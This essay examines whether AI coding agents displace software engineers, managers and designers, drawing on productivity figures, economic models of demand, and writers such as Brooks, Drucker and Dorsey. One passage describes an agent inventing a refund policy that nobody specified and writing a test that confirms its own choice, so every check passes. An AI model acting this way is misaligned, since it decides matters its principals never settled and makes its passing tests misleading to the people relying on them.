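# Whether AI that builds software from plain-language instructions displaces engineers, managers and designers

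## Who does what in making software, and what AI agents now do

Natural-language programming means getting working software by describing in ordinary language what it should do. For most of the history of computing, a person with an idea for a program had to write code or find somebody who could. Larger companies divided the work: one person decided what to build, another worked out how it should look, others wrote and checked the code, and a manager kept the work moving. AI systems now write much of the code. According to *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026), these tools became mainstream after the AI company Anthropic introduced Claude Code in February 2025, and a more reliable model released by Anthropic that November sped up their adoption.

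People in the software business disagree about what will happen to the jobs between the person who wants a product and the finished product. Some expect most of these jobs to disappear, because a founder or shop owner can now instruct the AI directly. Others expect cheaper software to lead to so many new products that companies will want more people who can work out what to build. Still others think the jobs of manager, designer and engineer will merge into one. Knowing what these people do helps in judging these predictions, and the work on one small feature is enough to show it.

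### One feature, from goal to release

Suppose an online shop sells a lot of group gifts. Its sales staff notice that customers often fill a basket for a friend's birthday and then abandon it, apparently because nobody wants to pay the full amount and then collect the others' shares. The business goal is to sell more group gifts, and somebody suggests letting customers split the bill.

The product manager decides what a product should do and in what order to build it, usually without supervising the engineers. For bill-splitting, the manager first asks whether it should come before the other things on the list, and whether gift cards might do the same job for less. The manager then works out the details, such as whether friends pay equal shares or for particular items, whether the shop holds the stock until the last person pays, and who gets the refund if the jumper is returned.

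The product manager's answers go into a specification, a statement of what the software must do that is precise enough to build from and check against. Part of it might read: "A customer can divide an order equally among two to six people. The shop charges nobody until everyone has entered a card. If anyone has not done so after 24 hours, the order lapses and the stock goes back on sale. The shares must add up to the total, to the cent." Translating the business goal, "sell more joint presents", into that paragraph mostly means making choices, and the goal determines hardly any of them.

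The designer decides how the product looks and how people use it. If the product lets friends split a purchase, for example, someone who receives a payment link from an unfamiliar shop may well take it for a scam, so the designer has to think about what that page shows first. The designer also has to work out how to tell four people that the fifth has not paid without antagonizing the fifth.

The engineers read the existing checkout code and find that it was written for one payment per order, an assumption that has probably spread into the receipts, refunds and accounts. Reworking it is system design, which means deciding how the software is structured internally, and the designer has no part in it. The engineers also handle arithmetic that nobody else thought about. Splitting $50 three ways gives $16.67 each after rounding, or $50.01 in total, so the code has to charge one person a cent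 less. Along the way, the engineers usually find gaps in the specification and go back to the product manager. Another engineer then does a code review, reading the changes before they join the main body of code.

The tester tries to break the result, for example by closing the browser halfway through or having two friends pay at the same instant, and reports the faults back. The engineering manager supervises the engineers and assigns and coordinates their work. For this feature, the manager chooses who builds it and notices that another team plans to replace the payment system in the same month. At release, the team might switch bill-splitting on for a few customers, watch for failed payments, and then open it to everyone.

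Companies divide this work differently. Ververs and colleagues describe a role as a set of activities, which project methods group in different ways. V-Modell XT, a heavily planned method, has dozens of roles. Scrum, a lighter and more flexible one, has only a few, though it still makes one person, the product owner, solely responsible for deciding the requirements. In a very small firm, one person may do everything described above.

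Each hand-off of work from one role to another takes explaining, waiting and correcting. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) cites studies in which developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15% of their working hours reviewing colleagues' code, while the author of a change routinely waits more than a day for useful comments. Many of those comments concern style or small improvements, or are questions about what the author meant. The bill-splitting feature passes from product manager to designer to engineer to reviewer to tester, then back to the engineer. If each of those five hand-offs involved a one-day delay, the feature would spend a full working week waiting, however fast people worked.

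### The same feature with a coding agent

A coding agent is an AI system that reads and edits files, runs commands and tests, and continues until a software task is done. It consists of a large language model, which produces text and code, and a harness, an ordinary program that connects the model to the files and tools on a computer.

Say the product manager pastes the specification into a coding agent and asks for the feature, with tests. The harness passes this to the model with a list of the available tools. The model typically starts by requesting a search of the shop's code for everything that touches payments. The harness runs the search and returns the results. After a few rounds, the searches find the rule that allows one payment per order. The model then edits the files and writes a test that divides $50 among three people and checks that the shares add up to exactly $50. The harness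 runs all the tests, old and new. Perhaps two old refund tests now fail, because the refund code was written for a single payment. The harness sends the error messages to the model, which produces a fix, and runs the tests again. The loop stops when every test passes or when the agent reaches a set limit, such as a command that requires a person's permission.

The largest body of evidence on how this works in practice is Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and each instruction from the person set off around ten actions by the agent, occasionally more than a hundred. An AI model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed them to the person or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to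 do, which approach to take, what counts as finished) but only about 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write). In the shop's case, the person would choose the 24-hour limit and Claude would choose where in the database to store it. These shares rely on an AI's reading of transcripts. They also leave out the substantial amount of work that agents do unattended, so the human share across all use is probably lower.

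Some of the human work comes before the agent starts. Ververs and colleagues studied what four experienced engineers wrote about their use of agents in 2025. All four settled the purpose, the constraints and the test of success before delegating anything, and they made the system design decisions themselves. An agent might draft a specification, but the engineers kept authority over it. It is hard to generalise from four hand-picked experts, but the researchers surveyed a wider group of developers in 2026 and found the same basic arrangement, with agents much more involved.

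People also have work to do while the agent is building. The specification above doesn't cover who gets the refund when one item is returned. An agent may fill the gap itself, for example by refunding whoever paid first, and then write a test that confirms this choice. All the tests then pass, even though nobody at the shop chose that refund policy. A person who is paying attention catches this and corrects it. Such corrections are common on longer jobs. *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026 by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gives figures for the company's own research staff. People stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

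The last step where people intervene is the check before release, and there is real disagreement about whether they should. Monperrus thinks mandatory human review of agents' code is a dead end, because reviewers cannot keep up with the volume and end up approving whatever looks plausible and passes its tests. Monperrus would have a separate agent do the reviewing and keep people for high-risk changes, new kinds of system design and code for which a named person must answer legally. This is an opinion paper with no new experiment, and Monperrus concedes that a reviewing agent may miss the same flaws that a similar model introduced when writing the code. The case for agent review is still strong for routine changes. Bill-splitting moves customers' money, so Monperrus would probably still want a person to review it.

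### How much agents do in late 2026

LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026. The figure comes from Anthropic's application in October to sell its shares to the public. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026) reports that, according to the amended application, the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. That increase is hard to interpret, because it doesn't mean that Anthropic's products became 45 times better.

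OpenAI has tried to get closer to measuring useful work by estimating how often agents finish researchers' tasks without human help. It published new estimates on 18 November 2026 in a second report titled *Research acceleration* (2026). The estimates vary widely by type of task, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded an estimated 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a new model, for problems. They succeeded 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Across all tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the rise could reflect researchers learning which tasks to delegate.

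Anthropic sells Claude Code and OpenAI sells Codex, so both companies have reason to want these tools to look good, though a 25% success rate is unflattering. A bigger problem with applying the figures to an ordinary software company is that OpenAI's staff use agents on a scale few other employers would pay for. In October, the median researcher there used $2,400 worth a day, at the prices OpenAI charges its customers.

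### Automating a task and removing a job

Claude writes 90% of Anthropic's code, by the company's own figure, but leads a much smaller share of its AI research and development. Anthropic estimates that this share reached 26% in August, up from below 1% in February. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) explains that leading means completing most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision, and that each task is weighted by the human working time it takes. The two figures cover different months and somewhat different work, and the 26% rests partly on Claude's own ratings. Still, the gap between them is large, and most of it is work other than writing code, so the 90% figure does not mean that Anthropic needs only a tenth of its engineers.

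A task is one activity, such as writing the refund code. A job is a bundle of tasks that an employer pays one person to do. When a machine takes over a task, the effect on the job depends on what else is in the bundle. Suppose a feature takes 100 hours of engineers' time, with 40 spent writing code and 60 spent reading, discussing, designing and checking. An agent that makes the writing ten times faster cuts those 40 hours to 4. The feature now takes 64 hours, so each engineer can complete about 56% more features. Even if the agent wrote the code instantly, the feature would still take 60 hours. The remaining tasks now take up nearly all of the engineers' time. OpenAI likewise predicts that the least automatable tasks will become the bottlenecks in its own research.

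The job survives in this example, but the number of engineers could still fall. Sixty-four engineers can now build what a hundred built before, so the shop could dismiss the other thirty-six. It could also keep all hundred and build about 50% more features, if its customers will pay for them.

Some work disappears without anyone losing a job. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours, where researchers brought experiments that would not run. Attendance fell during 2026 as coding agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding the sessions and used the time to improve its systems. Conversely, an engineering manager can become unnecessary even if no agent learns the manager's tasks. If one person and an agent can build a bill-splitting feature in an afternoon, there is little left to coordinate.

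Completing individual tasks faster does not guarantee that a company delivers software faster. Ververs and colleagues cite a McKinsey study from August 2026 in which 25% of organisations reported that coding agents had at least doubled their productivity, while 30% reported that productivity had fallen. The organisations with the largest gains most often credited redesigned workflows, which usually included redesigned developer roles. A company that gives its engineers an agent but keeps the same hand-offs may find that code reaches reviewers sooner and then waits for review.

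The shop's owner has an agent that can write most of the code for a feature like this one, and a staff hired before the agent existed. Which roles does the shop still need, and how many people in each?

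## The argument that AI removes the people between an idea and a product

One answer is that the shop's owner no longer needs most of these people. The engineers convert a specification into code, and a machine now does that for far less money. A smaller group of engineers needs less coordinating, so the shop needs fewer engineering managers. And if the owner can tell the agent directly that friends should be able to split a bill, nobody has to write a specification or draw a checkout page first, so the product manager and the designer become optional too. Some people who argue this way would cut the engineers but keep the product managers.

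### Engineers and the price of code

In early 2023, two years before coding agents became common, the computer scientist Matt Welsh published an opinion piece called "The End of Programming". He expected AI systems to write most software and compared programmers to dinosaurs waiting for a meteor, according to Communications of the ACM's *Catching the Vibe of Vibe Coding*.

Welsh (2023), in *Large language models and the end of programming*, a talk from that May, put prices on the idea. An engineer on a $220,000 salary costs about $312,000 a year once the employer has paid for taxes, benefits and free lunches, or $1,200 per working day. The engineer adds about 100 lines of code a day. A line comes to around ten tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies charge, and the model GPT-3 cost two cents per thousand tokens. Welsh put the machine's price for the same day's work at $0.12, a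 ten-thousandth of the engineer's. (Those inputs actually multiply out to two cents, so the gap is wider still.)

The calculation covers only writing the code. An agent also reads code, runs tests and throws away failed attempts, all of which uses tokens. The median researcher at OpenAI used coding agents only modestly at the start of 2026, but by mid-August was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, half the cost of Welsh's engineer. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's heaviest users use $23,000 worth a day. These researchers get far more than 100 lines for the money, so code is still much cheaper than it was. Spending has grown anyway because people ask for much more code.

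Christian Klein, chief executive of SAP, Europe's largest software company, took a similar view of engineers in June 2026. Human Resources Director's *All our human developers could be replaced by AI* (2026) quotes him on the chance that in three to four years there will be "actually no one developing software inside SAP any more". But he doesn't think SAP's staff of more than 110,000 has to shrink. The company wants more data scientists and "product managers who can vibe code" (program in natural language). Welsh's software team of the future also included a human product manager and a human code reviewer.

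Dash (2026), in *What do coders do after AI?*, describes the same substitution from the coders' side. Employers give the agents to lower-paid product staff, or managers instruct the agents themselves. Dash also warns that some owners wanted layoffs anyway and use AI as the excuse, so a chief executive's announcement is poor evidence that an agent replaced anyone. Vredenburgh and Wong (2026), in *Will AI replace coders*, add that what a model can do is not enough to predict what will happen at work. Technology leaders once expected virtual reality headsets to transform the office, but companies still use them mainly for a few purposes, such as training and design.

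An agent that matches an engineer's output replaces the engineer only if the employer wants no more software than before. The shop could spare 36 of its 100 engineers only on that condition. *We are all Product Engineers now* (Seldo, 2026) predicts that developers have a future, assuming that there is no upper limit to how much software people need. Seldo accepts that anyone who rejects this assumption probably thinks the profession is doomed. Seldo's examples of unmet need are the terrible websites of dentists and schools, which cannot afford better ones.

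Managers at the payments company Block instead started from the amount of work to be done when they cut 40% of its staff early in 2026 (Munis, 2026). In a podcast interview with Sequoia, Block's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, explains how they chose the size of the cut. They estimated how many people it would take to keep the service running, how many to satisfy regulators, and how many to keep growing as promised while rebuilding the company around AI. Then they added a buffer for mistakes, and Dorsey says they did make some.

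Cheaper software hardly changes the first two numbers. It could raise the third, but a company can also grow while it cuts jobs. According to *Human Resources Director*, Cloudflare's chief executive said AI had made 1,100 jobs there obsolete, although the company's revenue had grown 34% in a year.

### Jobs that nobody advertises

An employer can also use less labour without dismissing anybody. Tunguz, a venture investor, describes a team that would have hired two engineers to finish next year's plans but now finishes them with its existing staff. "The job postings never go live," Tunguz writes. Headcount stays flat, so there are no layoffs to report.

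Ordinary turnover can also shrink the staff without any dismissals. Suppose the shop has 100 engineers, a tenth of them leave each year, and it stops replacing them. It has 90 after one year, 73 after three and 66 after four, and it reaches the 64 it needs early in the fifth year. The people who lose out are those who would have applied for the unfilled jobs, and they can't identify which jobs they missed.

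This makes the loss hard to measure. Layoffs can be counted, but measuring unopened posts requires an estimate of how many a company would have opened without AI. By Tunguz's figures, open jobs at technology companies were 45% below their 2022 peak, though they had risen 16% since the start of 2026, from 227,000 to 264,000. Tunguz sees companies hiring again at a lower level, with coding agents making up the difference. That may be right, but the fall began in 2022, years before coding agents became common, so something else must explain at least the start of it. Openings then rose in a year when agents were improving quickly. Supporters of the argument can answer that openings would have risen faster without AI, but there is no way to check this.

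Tunguz expects the change to be quiet only at first. He predicts that most companies will put off restructuring until they miss a quarter's targets or the board loses patience, and will then make cuts in one quarter that might otherwise have taken five years. He cites Block as a company that acted all at once.

### Managers as relays

A company with fewer engineers has fewer people to supervise. Dorsey thinks that even with the same number of engineers, most managers would be unnecessary because of how they spend their time.

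Dorsey and Botha make this argument in *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, an essay from spring 2026. (Roelof Botha is a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia and sits on Block's board.) They start with the Roman army, in which eight soldiers shared a tent under one leader, ten tents made a century of eighty, six centuries a cohort, and ten cohorts a legion of about 5,000. One person can manage three to eight others, so a large organisation needs layers, and each layer slows the information passing through it. American railways copied this structure from the army in the 1840s and 1850s, and other companies copied the railways. In this account, a manager's job is to know what the team is doing and relay that up and down the chain.

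Block's staff work remotely, so their messages, code, documents and meetings already leave a record. Dorsey and Botha want an AI system to build a constantly updated picture of the company from that record, so people can get the background they need without going through a manager. They conclude that "there is no need for a permanent middle management layer".

This argument is partly convincing. In the bill-splitting example, an AI system with access to every team's plans could flag the clash over the payment system the day somebody wrote the second plan. Deciding which team has to wait is a different kind of work, because two people both want to go first and the one who loses has to keep working with the other.

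The idea is also much older than coding agents, and its record is poor. In *The Coming of the New Organization*, Drucker (1988), a leading writer on management, said that whole layers of management "neither make decisions nor lead" and serve mainly as "relays". One of America's largest defence contractors had found that perhaps six of its fourteen layers existed only because nobody had asked what information its top managers needed. Drucker forecast that within twenty years the typical large business would have fewer than half as many levels of management and at most a third as many managers. Dorsey and Botha, writing 38 years later, say that organisations still go back to hierarchy once they have thousands of people. An earlier forecast did worse. In *From Middle Management to Knowledge Organization*, Drucker recalls that experts in the early 1950s expected computers to have eliminated middle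 management by 1980. A twenty-year boom in middle management followed.

Dorsey and Botha reply that earlier attempts lacked a technology that could do the coordinating. Brian Halligan, who interviewed them for Sequoia, agrees from experience. About four years into building the software company HubSpot, he abolished titles and organisation charts, then brought them back nine months later. He says HubSpot lacked an intelligent system to help people make decisions. This explanation may be right, but the forecasters of the 1950s were also counting on a technology, a "total information system" that would let top managers or the computer itself make every decision.

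Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, offers a simple model of what would have to be different this time. Each person on a team takes up a share of the manager's time. AI shrinks the routine portion of that share. The rest, which Farach calls a floor, goes on consequential decisions that nobody can cheaply try out beforehand, and AI leaves it alone. In symbols:

c = f + (c₀ − f) / (1 + γK)

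Here c is the share of the manager's time that each person takes, c₀ is that share before AI, f is its floor, K is the amount of AI and γ is how effective the AI is at the routine portion. A manager can supervise at most 1/c people. As K grows, c falls towards f, so the largest possible team grows towards a limit of 1/f.

Suppose each person takes an eighth of a manager's time today, and that share cannot fall below a floor of a fortieth. A manager can then supervise eight people today and never more than forty. To get the number of layers, Farach divides the logarithm of the headcount by the logarithm of the team size and rounds up. For a company of 6,000, that gives five layers with teams of eight and three with teams of forty. The inputs are only illustrative, but 6,000 is roughly Block's headcount, and Dorsey told Sequoia that Block had about five layers at its deepest and wanted two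 or three by the end of 2026. Dorsey's ideal is no layers, with all 6,000 people reporting to the chief executive. In a working year of 2,000 hours, the chief executive would have twenty minutes per employee and no time for anything else, so this could work only if the floor were practically zero.

Nobody has measured the floor, and Farach acknowledges assuming that it exists. There is some evidence for the milder prediction that AI makes companies flatter. Farach cites a study of more than 3,100 American public companies, in which Ewens and Giroud found that firms reduced their layers of management after adopting AI. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), another theoretical paper, makes a similar prediction, with the pressure to replace people sometimes greatest in the middle of the hierarchy. Having fewer managers is still far from having none, and even Block is keeping "player-coaches",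 who help colleagues improve while doing the same kind of work themselves.

### The owner and the agent

Welsh said in 2023 that AI would open up computing to "anyone who can express themselves in natural language". If that is true, the product manager and the designer may be dispensable too. The shop's owner knows the customers and, with an agent, can describe a feature after breakfast, try it before lunch and change whatever looks wrong. Under the old arrangement, the same idea goes through five hand-offs, spends a week waiting and may lose some of its meaning. Ball, who co-founded the coding-agent company Amp Code, predicts in *What I believe about the future of software development* (2026) that the division into product manager, designer and engineer will disappear because it no longer makes sense.

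But the owner has to know what to ask for. "Sell more group gifts" leaves open almost all the choices in the specification, and an agent will often make those choices itself. Ball expects most of the remaining bugs to be "you asked for the wrong thing" bugs, and thinks that knowing how to solve business problems with software will matter more than ever. If Ball is right, the product manager's work will remain after the job title disappears, and whoever does it will need to be good at it.

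Dorsey has a good reply, that when trying things out takes almost no effort, nobody has to know the answer in advance. People at Block used to bring slides or documents to meetings, and now they bring working prototypes, which Dorsey says can be built in an hour. He also says the loss from choosing a wrong path and turning back is approaching zero. The shop's owner could have the agent build one version with equal shares and another where friends pay for particular items, show each to a few hundred customers, and keep whichever sells more. Farach's theory also allows for this, since computing power can take the place of judgement when trials are easy to run in parallel.

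It works for choices the shop can undo, such as a page layout the owner can drop the next day. Recovering money refunded to the wrong friend is much harder, and so is selling Christmas jumpers in January after holding them for groups who never paid. Dorsey doesn't think prototypes settle everything either. By Dorsey's estimate, the tools get about 80% of the way, and the rest depends on people's creativity, taste and judgement.

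### Whether AI also decides what to build

The argument so far implies fewer people per product. Dorsey and Botha come close to making a much stronger claim, that AI also decides what the product should be. They imagine a restaurant whose cash is running short ahead of a quiet season. Block's system detects the pattern, puts together a short-term loan with suitable repayments and offers it before the owner looks for one. "No product manager decided to build either solution," they write of this and a similar example. When the system cannot put together what a customer needs because a component is missing, that failure goes on the list of things to build next. The list replaces the roadmap, the plan of future features that product managers now base on their guesses about customers.

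However, somebody had to decide that Block should lend money at all. Dorsey told Sequoia that the board refused at first and agreed only after repeated pressure. By his account, everyone else in the company hated Cash App, Block's payment app for consumers, for two or three years, and it now makes up more than half of the business. In both cases one stubborn person overcame the opposition, and a list of failed customer requests seems unlikely to have produced the same decision.

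The list would also have gaps, because payment data contains very little about sales that never happened. Dorsey and Botha trust payments above other evidence, arguing that people lie in surveys and "abandon carts", whereas a payment is a fact. But the shop got the idea of bill-splitting from abandoned baskets.

When Halligan suggested that in such a company "the AI makes most of the decisions", Botha and Dorsey both disagreed. Botha said managers choose the company's goal, such as growth or profit per employee, and staff correct the system as it goes. Dorsey said that ideally customers make most of the decisions through what they ask for, and people then judge whether a request fits what the company wants to be. This is much more modest than the restaurant example, and it leaves people doing the central part of a product manager's job.

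Drucker saw the difficulty in 1988. A large orchestra can have hundreds of players and one conductor, with no managers in between, because everyone follows the same score. A business, he pointed out, has only "the score it writes as it plays". Udinmwen reports that even OpenAI, which is trying to automate its own research, says that "humans are still central to AI development".

### Who answers for failures

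Suppose the agent's refund rule pays the wrong friend 400 times before anyone notices. In the old team, the product manager chose the rule, the reviewer approved the code and the tester tried to break it, so the shop could work out who should have caught the mistake. An owner working alone with an agent is responsible for all three jobs. The owner can't fire the agent, and customers will want their money from the shop.

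Dorsey and Botha's solution is to make a named person responsible for each outcome. At Block, a "directly responsible individual" might spend 90 days in charge of reducing the loss of merchants in one part of the market, with authority to take people from other teams. They also want people to make the ethical decisions, handle new situations and take charge when a mistake could be ruinous. The need for responsible people therefore sets a minimum number of staff, though perhaps a low one, since a company can name one person as responsible for a great many products.

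The interviews that Vredenburgh and Wong describe give some reason to doubt that this would work well. Coders and other technical staff worried about having to stand behind what an AI had produced. One database manager insisted that "the ultimate output is my responsibility". Vredenburgh and Wong comment that it is hard to take responsibility for work that one did not produce and does not fully understand. The interviews record worries, so they can't show how much work one person can answer for. But it takes time to understand a refund rule well enough to defend it, and agents probably reduce that time less than they reduce the time spent writing the code. An owner who can't read the refund code has to trust it or pay someone who can read it.

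## The argument that cheaper software raises demand for people who can say what to build

An owner who needs fewer people for each feature may still employ more people overall, if lower costs lead the shop to build many more features. Many people in the software business expect this to happen across the economy. They also expect companies to compete by building more ambitious products, because every rival will have the same agents. They think the people in short supply will be those who can turn a goal such as "sell more group gifts" into a specification.

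### How demand decides the number of jobs

An industry's employment is its output divided by its output per worker. If each developer produces 50% more, the industry needs a third fewer developers for the same output. It needs more developers than before only if output grows by more than 50%.

Bessen (2018), in *AI and Jobs*, derives the condition for this. Bessen, an economist at Boston University, assumes that wages are the only cost and that competition makes firms pass every saving on to customers. With A for output per worker and w for the wage, the price is w/A, so a 50% rise in A cuts the price by a third. How much more people then buy depends on the elasticity of demand, ε, which is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. If ε stays constant, the quantity grows in proportion to A^ε. Dividing by output per worker shows how employment changes:

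employment ∝ A^ε / A = A^(ε − 1)

A 50% rise in productivity takes A from 1 to 1.5. If ε is 1.5, people buy 84% more software and employment rises by 22%. If ε is 0.5, they buy 22% more software and employment falls by 18%. If ε is 1, employment does not change.

When elasticity is between 0 and 1, a range that is easy to overlook, demand for software grows as the price falls, but jobs disappear. In *Software Engineers Are Not Horses*, a blog essay from June 2026, dr0l3 defends engineers' jobs on the same assumption as Seldo, that the need for software has no upper limit. Even an unlimited need doesn't protect the jobs. With an elasticity of 0.5, people buy more software every time the price drops, but each drop still eliminates jobs.

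Optimists usually appeal to the Jevons paradox, the economist William Stanley Jevons's 1865 observation that more efficient use of coal led people to burn more of it. Aaron Levie, who runs the document-management company Box, applies it to office work. Willison (2025) quotes Levie's forecast that most AI use will go into things nobody does today, including software projects that nobody would otherwise have started. In O'Reilly's *The World Needs More Software Engineers* (2026), Levie says engineers have mostly worked at technology companies because software projects cost too much to justify elsewhere. If agents make an engineer two to ten times as productive, he expects marketing, legal and accounting departments to find projects for engineers too.

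The number of jobs this creates depends on how many projects were only slightly too expensive before. Bessen takes the idea from the French engineer Jules Dupuit, who pointed out in 1844 that when stone gets cheaper, people find new uses for it, such as paving roads. The same applies to the shop's list of possible features. At Welsh's $1,200 a day, 100 hours of engineering costs $15,000 and 64 hours costs $9,600. Suppose the shop already builds the 20 features a year that are worth more than $15,000 to it, which takes 2,000 hours. With an agent, those 20 take 1,280 hours, and the shop can also build every feature worth between $9,600 and $15,000. If the list has five such features, the engineers' total hours fall to 1,600. If it has fifteen, they rise to 2,240.

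Eventually there is less software left that is worth building. In Bessen's model, demand is elastic while most possible buyers can't afford a product and inelastic once most needs are met. His estimate of the elasticity for American cotton cloth falls from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995. In *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, Bessen (2026) thinks demand for software has been elastic for decades and sees no mass unemployment of developers coming soon. But he says job growth could end if demand becomes saturated or if software no longer needs any human labour. Cloth took more than a century to reach saturation, whereas agents may cut the cost of software much faster, and a shop's checkout has room for only so many options before customers get confused. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) rightly treats the size of the demand response as an empirical question that productivity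 figures cannot settle.

The formula also rests on optimistic assumptions. Suppose developers' wages are half the price of a product, and the rest pays for servers, sales staff and support. A 50% rise in developers' productivity then cuts the price by 17%, and with an elasticity of 1.5 the number of developer jobs falls by 12%. Jobs grow only if the elasticity is above about 2.2. A firm that keeps the whole saving as profit sells no more than before and needs a third fewer developers.

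However, the formula leaves out new and better products, which can raise demand without any fall in price. Bessen thinks creating such products is much of what technology does. In *AI's effects on programming jobs*, Seldo expects better software, more software of today's quality and a huge amount of worse software, all at once. He also expects many more developers, though the new ones would earn less on average than today's.

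### When every rival has the same agents

Competition is already part of the formula, since a firm without rivals has little reason to cut its prices. It may also change what firms choose to build. Morones writes on a personal blog that being able to build something difficult used to give a company an advantage. A company that took six months to build a recommendation engine had a six-month lead over its competitors, but it loses that lead if they can build one in days.

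Suppose bill-splitting works, and three other gift shops add it within a month. Customers come to expect it, so the shop can't drop the feature, but it no longer wins business and nobody will pay extra for it. To get ahead again, the shop needs something its rivals can't get from a short instruction to an agent. Perhaps friends in four countries could each pay in their own currency while a supplier near the recipient sets the present aside. Somebody would have to decide who bears a change in the exchange rate, what the supplier gets if the order lapses, and whose money it is when one friend drops out. Agents can write the code for all of this, but it requires far more decisions than splitting $50 three ways.

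If that happens generally, companies will spend much of the time they save on making products more elaborate, and they will need people who can work out the details. In *The Efficiency Paradox*, Osmani expects the bottleneck to move from "can we build this?" to "should we build this?", which calls for different skills.

One problem with this argument is that a rival that copies bill-splitting copies the decisions along with the code. It doesn't have to work out whether to hold the stock for 24 hours or a week, because it can look at the shop's checkout. Easy copying therefore lowers the reward for good translation too, at least for anything customers can see. If the shop's best protection is its contract with the overseas supplier, it may be better off hiring someone good at negotiating with suppliers than another product manager.

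### Deciding what to build as the bottleneck

More software, or more ambitious software, would mean work for both engineers and product managers. Demand might still shift towards people who decide what to build, because agents speed up some parts of the job much more than others.

In the earlier example, an agent cut the engineers' time on a feature from 100 hours to 64. Deciding, designing and checking still take 60 hours, so their share of the total rose from 60% to 94%.

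The best-known advocate of this view is Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who founded the online AI school DeepLearning.AI. In *AI Product Managers Will Be In-Demand* (January 2025), Ng compared coding to cars and product management to gasoline. When cars got cheaper, more people bought them and demand for gasoline rose. He argued that cheaper coding should likewise raise demand for people who can write clear specifications for valuable products. *How AI Coding Changes Product* (2025) reports that Ng told an audience at the start-up investor Y Combinator that product management was not speeding up as fast as engineering. He named this problem in *How to Get Through the Product Management Bottleneck* (July 2025).

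Ng's main evidence is the number of engineers per product manager. In early 2025 he gave 6:1 as an example and said 4:1 to 10:1 was typical. By April 2026, in *AI-Native Software Development Needs Generalists*, he reported that some teams were lowering the ratio from about 8:1 to as low as 1:1.

A falling ratio of engineers to product managers is less encouraging for product managers than it sounds, because it can happen with many new product management jobs or with none. At six engineers to one product manager, a feature that takes engineers 100 hours takes a product manager about 17. If an agent cuts the engineers' time to 64 hours, the ratio drops below four to one. But a company with 100 engineers and 17 product managers can reach that ratio by dismissing 36 engineers and hiring no one. It needs more product managers, about 26, only if it keeps all its engineers and builds 56% more features.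 The outcome depends on how much more software people want.

Ng's observations also come largely from small teams at an early stage, where an agent helps most. His slides for a Stanford course in autumn 2025 put the gain at ten times for prototypes but only 50% for production software. With a 50% gain, the shop's feature would still take 87 hours, and the ratio would hardly change. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so the gap between prototypes and production software has probably narrowed.

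Broader data do suggest that something other than coding was holding teams back. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) cites records from the analytics company Faros AI on more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams. The developers wrote more code with AI, but their companies saw no measurable improvement in how fast they delivered software. The paper explains this with a model in which people have to specify and check the fraction of each task that is new to the agent. As long as that fraction is above zero, human work grows in proportion to the size of the task. A better agent shrinks the fraction, so people do less work on a task of a given size, but a project ten times as large still needs ten times as much human work.

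The data don't show that product managers were what was missing. Much of the 60 hours is checking, and an engineer who can read the refund code may be better at that than anyone who writes specifications. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the limit is the human time available for verification, which does not grow as agents produce more. Other departments can cause delays too. Ng describes features his teams built so quickly that the marketing staff scrambled to work out how to explain them, and products built in a day that lawyers needed a week to review.

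### Why saying what to build is hard

People who think translation will stay scarce can draw on a much older argument. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, made it in *No Silver Bullet* (1986). He divides the difficulties of making software into accidental ones, which come from the tools, and essential ones, which belong to the problem. Getting a programming language's syntax right is an accidental difficulty, while making the receipts, refunds and accounts all agree on who paid for what is an essential one that remains whoever writes the code.

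Some essential difficulty comes from arbitrary facts. A payment company might release a hold on a card after five days, for example, while a supplier takes seven to confirm stock. Somebody has to find out these facts, because they can't be deduced, and then decide what the shop will do about them.

Brooks used the distinction to argue that tools can raise productivity only so far. Eliminating every accidental task makes a team ten times as productive only if those tasks took up more than nine-tenths of its time. If an agent did all the shop's coding instantly and for free, output would rise by only two-thirds.

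Brooks thought the hardest part of building software was "deciding precisely what to build", and that clients can't just tell a developer the answer because they "do not know what they want". They usually haven't thought of the questions they would need to answer. The shop's owner wants friends to be able to split a bill, but has never wondered what happens when the person who paid the largest share returns the jumper. Brooks also said that nobody can specify a modern product completely and correctly before building and trying some versions of it.

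The last point also supports Dorsey's case for cheap trials. Brooks recommended quick prototypes as one of the few promising ways to attack the essential difficulty, and agents have made prototypes very cheap. An owner who can't describe the right checkout may recognise it on the fourth attempt. But somebody still has to check the prototypes and notice if they all fail to handle returns.

Brooks was also wrong about what machines could do. He found it "hard even to imagine" how generating programs from a statement of the problem could spread beyond special cases such as sorting. Coding agents now do this for ordinary software. His claim about deciding what to build doesn't depend on that forecast, but his mistake is a reason not to assume that the remaining human work is safe because it looks hard.

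Edsger Dijkstra, another pioneer of computer science, attacked programming in ordinary language in a note from the late 1970s, *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*. He argued that a machine that understood English would not necessarily save people work, because communicating with the machine is work too, and changing how they communicate can increase the work on both sides. Formal languages have a few simple rules that exclude most nonsense, but in their native tongue, he wrote, people easily make statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious". He thought Greek mathematics got stuck because it relied on words and pictures, and that modern science could not begin without symbols.

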